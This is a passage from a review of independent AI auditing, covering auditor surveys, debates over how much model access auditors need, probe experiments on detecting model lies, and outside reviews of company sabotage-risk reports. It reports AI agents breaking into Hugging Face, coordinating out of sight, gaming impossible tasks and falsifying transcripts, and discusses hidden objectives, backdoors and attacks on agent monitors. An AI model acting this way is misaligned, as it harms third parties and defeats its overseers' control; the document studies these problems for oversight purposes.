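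Regulators can investigate companies and fine them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Government AI institutes have technical staff and public money, but they often rely on developers' cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes of nine countries and the EU. It also writes guidance for outside evaluators, and its *Best Practice* covers how to run automated tests.

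### The 2022 field scan

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. They interviewed ten leading figures and then sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit, and between 43 and 46 auditors answered the main questions about their practice.

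These auditors mostly checked data and statistics. About 78% said they assessed accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness on training or sample data, and 74% looked at real-world outcomes. About half checked whether people could report harm, and 24% checked whether whistleblowers had protection. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Age, sex, and race or ethnicity were the only protected characteristics that more than half of the auditors said they considered. A scientist at pymetrics said that samples of very small groups, such as transgender applicants, were often too small to analyse.

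Few auditors published their work. Of the 43 who were asked in the survey for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied audit results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said clients "simply won't hire me" if she demands disclosure. When asked to name the best auditors, respondents tended to choose people who publish, but it is hard to judge audits that aren't public.

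Nineteen of the 46 auditors surveyed (41%) called it critical to include the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that showed them doing so. The others may have included these people but been unable to share evidence because of confidentiality, and the survey responses do not show whether they did.

The auditors named companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of auditing as their two biggest barriers. Some interviewees said company lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination, because knowing might create legal liability. Even with a willing client, 65% of auditors got no commitment to fix problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that the client did not make.

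That 80% isn't directly comparable with the ICO's experience with recruitment companies, which accepted nearly all its recommendations. The 80% includes any auditor who had even one recommendation out of fifty rejected, while the ICO's figure is a share of all its recommendations. The ICO's figure also covers what companies agreed to do, not what they did. Still, companies have an obvious reason to take more notice of the ICO, because it can fine them.

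Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Require independent audits, against clear standards, for both owners and operators of AI systems.
- Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
- Require disclosure of the main findings.
- Set up standard ways to report harm and respond to it.
- Involve the people most likely to suffer harm.
- Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

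Some 95% of respondents supported mandatory audits, though they split over whether to cover every system (42%) or only high-stakes ones (53%). Accreditation was much less popular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among the regulatory options. It might exclude journalists and community groups, who have found some of the worst problems. (California has since legislated for a register of AI auditors.)

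The respondents were not a random sample. Ninety were in the United States, and the survey was only in English. Even with a random sample of 46 auditors, the 41% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Comparisons between types of auditor are even less reliable, because only 16 respondents had done audits under contract and only 11 had done them without one. Among those who worked under contract, 58% reported lacking access to data or technical details they needed, compared with 50% of those without a contract. The survey is better evidence of what auditors wanted and found difficult than of how well they audited. It is also four years old and predates ChatGPT.

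### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of audits instead of asking auditors about them. They collected 341 academic papers published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2022. They also examined the work of selected news outlets, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies, along with audit reports that companies had commissioned.

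Audits by journalists had the most consequences. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Journalists also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Campaign groups often had an effect through the courts. The consequences of consultancies' work and academic audits were usually unclear, though the academic audits included exceptions such as *Gender Shades* and an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators then withdrew.

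Birhane and colleagues attribute much of the difference to auditors' goals. The most effective auditors named a particular product, said what should change and worked with the people affected. Of the academic papers that audited products, models or algorithms, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" in the abstract and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, its target and how it is communicated can matter more than its timing or whether the auditor has a contract with the company.

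This is plausible, but the comparison favours journalists. It compares two of the most prominent newsrooms with every qualifying paper from a large set of conferences, and many newspaper investigations change nothing. The search also left out general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some influential academic audits may have appeared. Journalists may also choose systems that are already controversial, which companies and governments might have changed anyway. And if a company fixes its hiring software after a confidential audit, outsiders can't count the fix. A fairer test would track the outcomes of all audits by a representative sample of each kind of auditor, including audits that nobody noticed.

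### Deciding what to test and controlling the means

Only one auditor in Africa answered the 2022 survey. Adan and colleagues used published documents to study Africa specifically. From more than 200 sources, they chose twelve African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They also recorded each institute's part in three joint tests by the international network of government institutes: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025.

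Their analysis separates design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which harms count and how to score the answers, while infrastructure authority is control over the models, computers, data and money that the test needs. For example, Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura by translating two English tests into six African languages. It used Uhura to test OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could publish its results, but the companies could withdraw access, and the researchers could not examine the models' internals.

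Adan and colleagues grade independence by whether participants could choose, run, publish and continue their own evaluations. The projects compare as follows:

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside institutions | Outside institutions | Multilingual joint test | None |
| Outside institutions | Outside institutions | Medical language model study; fetal ultrasound study | Not assessed |
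| Shared | Outside institutions | Kenya's part in the agent test | Minimal |
| African team | Outside institutions | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language tests) | Partial |
| African team | Shared | InkubaLM (a small language model) | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird (speech recognition); SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | High |
| African team | No models run | Critique of a medical benchmark; review of AI in universities | Limited to the critique or review |

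Auditors who had design authority without full infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

The two projects with high independence also had an easier task than most external auditors. Sunbird tested speech models that it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models, so neither needed a company's permission to examine a closed product. An auditor of GPT-5.5 would need that permission however much money and computing power it had, as the UK institute found. Funding alone therefore won't secure independence for external audits, and someone also has to guarantee access to the model.

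High independence need not be expensive. Sunbird used about 20 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, paid for by a grant, and SAfriSenti used university computers and ordinary paid cloud services. The fetal ultrasound study used a single consumer-grade graphics card in Spain and scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but none had a documented part in the design or analysis, and money for hardware alone would not have changed that.

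A participant can influence a test's design without running the models, as Kenya's institute appears to have done. In the multilingual test, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent test, they also built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added regional risks to the exercise, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

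National income does not fully explain this, because Canada's institute also has no record of running models in any of the three tests. Documents can't show whether the two institutes wanted to run models or had agreed to specialise, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which could help settle this.

They also point out that in the agent test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring. Across scoring models, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%. Lack of control doesn't always explain high disagreement, though. In the earlier multilingual test, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan's institute had co-led that exercise. A shortage of training data in some languages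 could explain part of the problem regardless of who runs the test, but local reviewers are still needed to notice it.

### The shortage of qualified people

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, auditing, standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditing AI requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should certify these skills. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate modules, since auditing banking software requires different knowledge from auditing social media.

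Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with AI companies' staff and contractors. They cite Miranda Bogen and colleagues' warning that shared friendships and ideas about risk could create a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers overlook the same problems. Hiring more people from the same circle would ease the shortage without fixing this weakness. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want teams that also include interviewers, experts in the field where people use the system, and sometimes members of affected communities. Their organisations work on AI evaluation and could benefit from the investment in training that they recommend.

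Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, sets a more demanding standard: he told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited". For example, a company might build a recruitment assistant with engineers, data collectors, interface designers and lawyers. An audit team of only engineers might test the model thoroughly but not notice that the company had no right to use the CVs in the training data, or that the interface nudges recruiters to accept every ranking.

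The argument is strongest for audits of a whole company. A test with paired CVs can reveal discrimination even if nobody on the audit team could have built the assistant. One person may also be able to cover several roles, particularly at a small company. Matching a frontier developer role for role would require many of the scarce specialists that developers also want to hire. An auditor with a smaller team can narrow the question and say which parts of the development process nobody examined.

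It is hard to say how severe the shortage is, because the evidence is mostly testimony, not counts of vacancies or failed audits. Small interview studies are useful for discovering that a problem exists. If a difficulty affected one auditor in five, 15 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But interviewees are rarely a random sample, and 15 are too few to show whether the true share is nearer 10% or 40%. *Audit Cards* (2025), whose interviewees included staff of outside evaluators, conducted only ten interviews and excluded two because they were off the record.

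Auditors also have fewer chances to practise than the volume of research suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, found that more than 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. It contrasts AI with aviation, where outside auditors must complete a specified training course. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic laboratories as well. For instance, an examiner could give several teams the same model with a known fault and see which teams find it.

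## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Researchers can use a model with a known fault to test both auditors and the conditions they work under. If some teams may inspect the model's weights while others may only send it questions, comparing their results shows how much the extra access helps. Researchers have run few experiments of this kind, so most of the debate about access has relied on argument rather than experimental results.

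### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A prompt of 20 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, can take $10^{80}$ forms. Random sampling will soon find a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, but it may never find a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box results depend on the techniques the evaluator uses to draw out a model's abilities.

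With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see what someone who stole it might get it to do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability often survives, and a little further training can bring it out.

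Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but even if every pair tested matches, an untested pair might not. If nobody could tell the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to them. However, this result is unlikely for a capable model, whose activations will usually reflect what users say about themselves, and a failure to find that information may only mean that the method was too weak.

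Documents and training data help auditors choose their tests. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from similar backgrounds, an auditor would know which social biases to look for first. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead regulators and the public to stop looking for problems.

### A working auditor's reply

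Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA disagreed within weeks. Her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) goes through the limitations that Casper and colleagues list and rejects each of them. O'Neil says she does not have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how the system treated real people. In her view, an audit that finds the system treated Black patients badly has succeeded. She thinks engineers should find the cause, because an auditor paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. She also doesn't mind if a system's reasoning is flawed, as long as it consistently passes a good battery of tests for discrimination.

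This argument is persuasive for software with a settled use and a long record of decisions, such as a system that ranks patients for extra care. It is less so for an unreleased general model, which has no such record, or for a failure that might happen once and be catastrophic. O'Neil's audits also depend on historical data as well as queries. Companies provide the data voluntarily or because a regulator insists, and Casper and colleagues would count this as outside-the-box access. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles suggest, since both want information that only the company holds. They disagree about whether it needs to include the model's internals.

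*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, however it works internally. Documents cannot provide this evidence because a company may describe its system inaccurately.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access. A leaked model could help competitors or criminals, and internal documents may contain trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues add that access can expose personal information. An audit might also reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or get it sued.

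Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards against leaks. A company could run the auditor's calculations on its own servers, as with OpenMined's software, so that nobody could copy the weights. It could also host auditors in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear sites host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Auditors who disclose secrets could face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues think that with these measures, auditors need not pose more risk than the company's own employees, who sometimes leave for competitors.

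That seems achievable for a visiting team, but remote access is harder. Some calculations would reveal enough to reconstruct parts of the model, and nobody has settled how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. None of the safeguards helps with the fear of embarrassment, since an audit in a secure room can still produce unfavourable findings.

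### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rather than one standard of access for every audit. The costs in the table are very rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Time | What the auditor still has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, word probabilities, some documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
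| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across teams | Months | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
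| AAL-4, very high | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also check that the model being tested was the one customers use, and would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which could reveal that the company had published only its favourable results. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined attempt at deception, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms treaties.

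They want audits of all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1, and audits of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without further research.

The levels are useful mainly because they require auditors to state what they took on trust. But they are based on experience in other industries and on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 team would catch than an AAL-1 team. Each higher level also adds access, time and staff at once, so a successful AAL-2 audit would not show which of the three was responsible. Some of the contributors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could carry out these audits.

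### The hidden-objective experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the effect of access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained an objective into a language model and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as direct evidence about access.

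The result fits what Casper and colleagues would predict, but four teams provide only weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with black-box access. With three black-box teams that all failed and three other teams that all succeeded, the corresponding chance would be one in twenty. A single black-box team also provides very little evidence about how often such teams fail, because even if half of them would succeed, there would be a one in two chance of seeing this one fail.

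The successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the comparison cannot show which helped more. The distinction matters to companies deciding what to share, because sharing data raises different concerns from sharing a model. The experiment also involved only one model and one objective.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues avoided the shortage of teams by replacing the human auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. They could train and test thousands of probes under different conditions. They also asked whether an auditor with little access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power, which a company that refuses to open its model might agree to provide instead.

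Their procedure starts with a task that has a known answer, such as measuring a model's bias, and a way to score the auditor. The probe receives whatever information the auditor would have and learns to produce the answer from labelled examples. Each set of resources is a combination

$$r=(\ell,n,p)$$

where $\ell$ is the level of access, $n$ the number of queries and $p$ the number of parameters in the probe, which stands for computing power. The lowest level of access gives only the model's output. The next adds the probabilities or raw score behind that output, and further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

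The researchers train a probe for every combination on a grid and score it on cases held back from training. Let $P(r)$ be the best score that any of the probe designs they try achieves with resources $r$. A level curve connects all the combinations with the same score:

$$\{\,r : P(r)=c\,\}$$

If a curve slopes from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, and the curve shows how many more. If the curve is parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

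$P(r)$ is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might do more with the same resources. The procedure requires the true answers and every level of access, which a working auditor would not have, but researchers can use it to find out what auditors should ask for. Goyal and colleagues applied it to three tasks and ran every combination 64 times with different random draws.

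### Fairness gaps in 1,650 classifiers

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's selection rates for two groups. Because each classifier has only one gap, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. They used 1,155 to train the probes and 253 for the final test. The probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's responses.

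More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

Simple statistics would predict the result for data. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything an auditor needs to measure it. The main difficulty is sampling error, and seeing the hidden layers does not enlarge the sample. If both groups' selection rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 points with 100.

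The result for computing power is less convincing. With 100 queries, the main version of the probe received 5,450 numbers, and a small parameter budget left its layers only one or two units wide, so it is unsurprising that a larger probe did better. But an auditor who wants a selection-rate gap can calculate each group's rate of favourable answers and subtract, which takes almost no computing power beyond running the model. Larger probes probably helped because it is hard to teach a neural network to do this calculation.

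### False reports from 1,500 classifiers

An audit is useless if the company reports answers its system didn't give. In the second task, the probe had to classify whether a reported response was the model's actual response to the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and mixed honest reports with false but plausible ones.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe received only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing,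 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. They suggest that the layer nearest the input preserves information about the query that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

Access was plainly the most useful resource here, and no level curve connected the lowest level of access to a good result. But these gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, so even with full access the probes would often have mistaken an honest report for a false one. (The average includes probes that had seen a single query per model, which did little better than chance.)

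If the product is on sale, an auditor can also send the same queries from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers with those the company reported, an option the experiment left out. This requires no internal access, but it is impossible before release and harder when answers vary at random. Auditors with internal access still need such checks, because they have to establish that the internals belong to the system in use.

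### Lies by four language models

The third task used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The conversations came from a dataset called Liars' Bench. In each one, hidden instructions told the model to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and normally got that statement right. For example, when asked whether Bishkek was a city, Llama replied that it was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instructions.

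Mistral's results, averaged over the 64 runs with the largest probe, show how one resource can replace another:

| Labelled conversations | Reply text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus four hidden layers | Plus six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.614 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| 180 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| 560 | 0.728 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.949 | 0.968 |
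| 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.989 |

An auditor can reach an AUROC of about 0.88 with 100 labelled conversations and four hidden layers (0.885), 180 conversations and one hidden layer (0.884), or 3,000 conversations and only the word probabilities (0.883). The differences between these scores are too small to matter. If Mistral's developer refused to reveal any hidden layers, the auditor could therefore ask for 3,000 labelled conversations instead, about 17 times as many as it would need with one layer. If the developer also withheld the word probabilities, the auditor would reach only 0.798 even with 3,000 conversations.

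How far extra data can make up for less access depends heavily on the model. For Gemma, 3,000 conversations with word probabilities scored 0.932, about the same as 100 conversations with one hidden layer (0.930). For Qwen, the scores were 0.884 and 0.983, so no amount of data in the experiment could replace the hidden layer. Llama's scores were 0.915 and 0.936. A rule that set the trade-off between data and access using Mistral would give an auditor of Qwen far too little access.

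The experiment may also understate how useful data is. Mistral's 3,000 conversations covered only about 300 different statements, because the same statements appeared repeatedly with different wording around them. A set with 3,000 different statements might have helped more.

Access to more than one hidden layer added little. With 3,000 conversations, the AUROC averaged across the four models was 0.863 with the reply text, 0.904 with word probabilities, 0.981 with one hidden layer and 0.993 with all six. A company worried about leaks could therefore share one layer and still give the auditor most of the benefit. Computing power mattered little, since a probe 25 times as large raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did about as well as the neural networks in most cases.

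### Lies of a different kind

In practice, an auditor does not know in advance how a model will lie. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lies from the dataset. In some conversations, a user stated a harmful purpose, and the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or falsely denied knowing the answer. In others, the model falsely described its own character.

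With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers, more access made some probes worse. The AUROC for Llama fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and for Mistral it fell from 0.56 to 0.47, which is no better than chance. More training data also slightly lowered the average AUROC on the new kinds of lie for probes that used hidden layers.

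When Goyal and colleagues compared only replies in which Qwen denied knowing the answer, its probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.62. The AUROC on the full set was 0.87, but every lie in that set was a denial, while many of the honest replies were not, so a probe could score well just by recognising denials.

The probes had most likely learned, in part, to detect that a model was following an instruction to deceive. Their input did not include the instruction, but the model had processed it, so its activations could carry traces of it. This would also make the hidden layers look more useful in the original test than they would be for catching a model that lies without being told to. An auditor with full access could therefore report near-perfect accuracy on instructed lies and still miss the uninstructed lies that an audit needs to catch.

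### From small models to large ones

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and, going by their published layer sizes, had 865 adjustable parameters each. Llama has about 80 million times as many. Some of the probes were far larger than the models they audited, but nobody could afford a probe larger than a frontier model.

The finding that data matters more than access for measuring fairness gaps will probably carry over to large language models, because it depends on how a gap is defined and not on how the classifier works. An auditor would still have to count enough decisions for each group. Choosing realistic prompts is the harder problem with a large model, and the experiment did not address it because its queries came from the same artificial distribution that defined the true gap.

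The evidence for the finding about false reports is weaker. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on around 1,050 classifiers with the same structure as those in the test, and they knew which of each classifier's reports were false. An auditor of a new frontier model would have no comparable training data. It is still safe to conclude that a yes-or-no answer alone reveals little about where it came from. But the experiment cannot show how much access would be enough with a large model, or that the layer nearest the input would be as useful there.

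The lie-detection results come from four models of realistic size, though smaller than the leading ones, and even these four differed considerably from one another. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not represent all audits and that the behaviour of large models on other tasks is still unknown.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models on records from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent on care. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 sound ones. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of its type.

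This is good evidence that queries can be enough to audit a small model. The stroke models used only 25 facts about each patient, so an auditor could vary them systematically, but no auditor could try every prompt that someone might type into a chatbot. The flaws were also large, and the instructions named the three types to look for. Precision was poor. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but tiny. A simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

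Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, which barely improved its description of them. But both networks were sound, so the comparison does not show whether weights would have helped it find a flaw. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question for large models, in which many teams, randomly assigned different levels of access and amounts of data, search the same models for several kinds of planted fault. Until someone does, it would be sensible for a regulator to set access separately for each audit question. Thousands of real hiring decisions from a company may be enough for a bias auditor, while an auditor looking for deception has good reason to ask for access to at least one hidden layer and for examples of more than one kind of lie.

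## Investigations and evaluators inside AI companies

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what auditors should find, but nobody knows in advance what an investigation inside a real AI company should find. Each of these investigations has also had its own question, access and publication rules, so it is safer to read them as separate case reports than to compare their results. METR has done much of this work. In 2025 it was reviewing a company's documents, and by late 2026 six of its staff were working in that company's offices.

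### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acting on its own might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied heavily on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines how well the evidence supports these arguments.

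Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not see: the report without redactions, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then asked, in writing and in interviews, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the review would depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

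METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, too simple to need writing out, which Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the conclusion does not carry over to later models.

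The review also led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which METR judged reasonable on balance. They mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models, information that competitors would like to have.

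Readers therefore got a better-argued report and an outsider's assurance that the redactions hid nothing improper. But METR had tested Claude models only for other purposes, and for this review it relied mainly on what Anthropic provided. If Anthropic had left out an awkward result, METR might not have known. The checklist helps a little, because a company that must confirm an assumption in writing can't mislead the reviewer just by staying silent.

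### When the reviewer disagrees

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports both favourably and critically, which makes its favourable reviews more credible. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February risk report in a review published that May, concluding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research.

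Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The risk could still have been low, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but the criticism shows that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic even though the company had cooperated with it.

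METR has also tested companies' safeguards from the inside. According to METR's list of projects, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in work published in March 2026. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI for a report in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses, though a short exercise cannot show how many remain.

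### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. While its investigation was still under way, OpenAI let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. The researchers were to answer seven agreed questions, including what the agents did and when, how they collaborated, and how they reasoned about joining an attack they recognised as outside their task. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process,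 and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The original plan gave the researchers two days on OpenAI's premises. After they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two more days, when they also ran further experiments. In their second report to OpenAI, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and on a third two-day visit they received a fuller set of transcripts. The investigation would have been considerably weaker if OpenAI had held them to the original plan, and nothing in the published terms suggests that they could have insisted on returning.

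The team had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, plus about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, so they could not put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Anthropic's researchers had used Petri to run this kind of test when they studied what led models to report their employers.

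The findings were striking all the same:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many had tasks that were impossible, which nobody had intended, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.
- They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.
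- About 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

The third finding corrected the public account. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first report as saying that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. This correction matters for prevention because storing the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

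Some of the figures are imprecise. To estimate how far one agent was directing the others, the team randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received assignments from it, directly or through others. With so few agents, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The team had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the test. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The researchers saw no sign that the AI analysts were lying, but an investigator would ideally use a model with no connection to the incident.

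### What OpenAI could remove, and what the work cost

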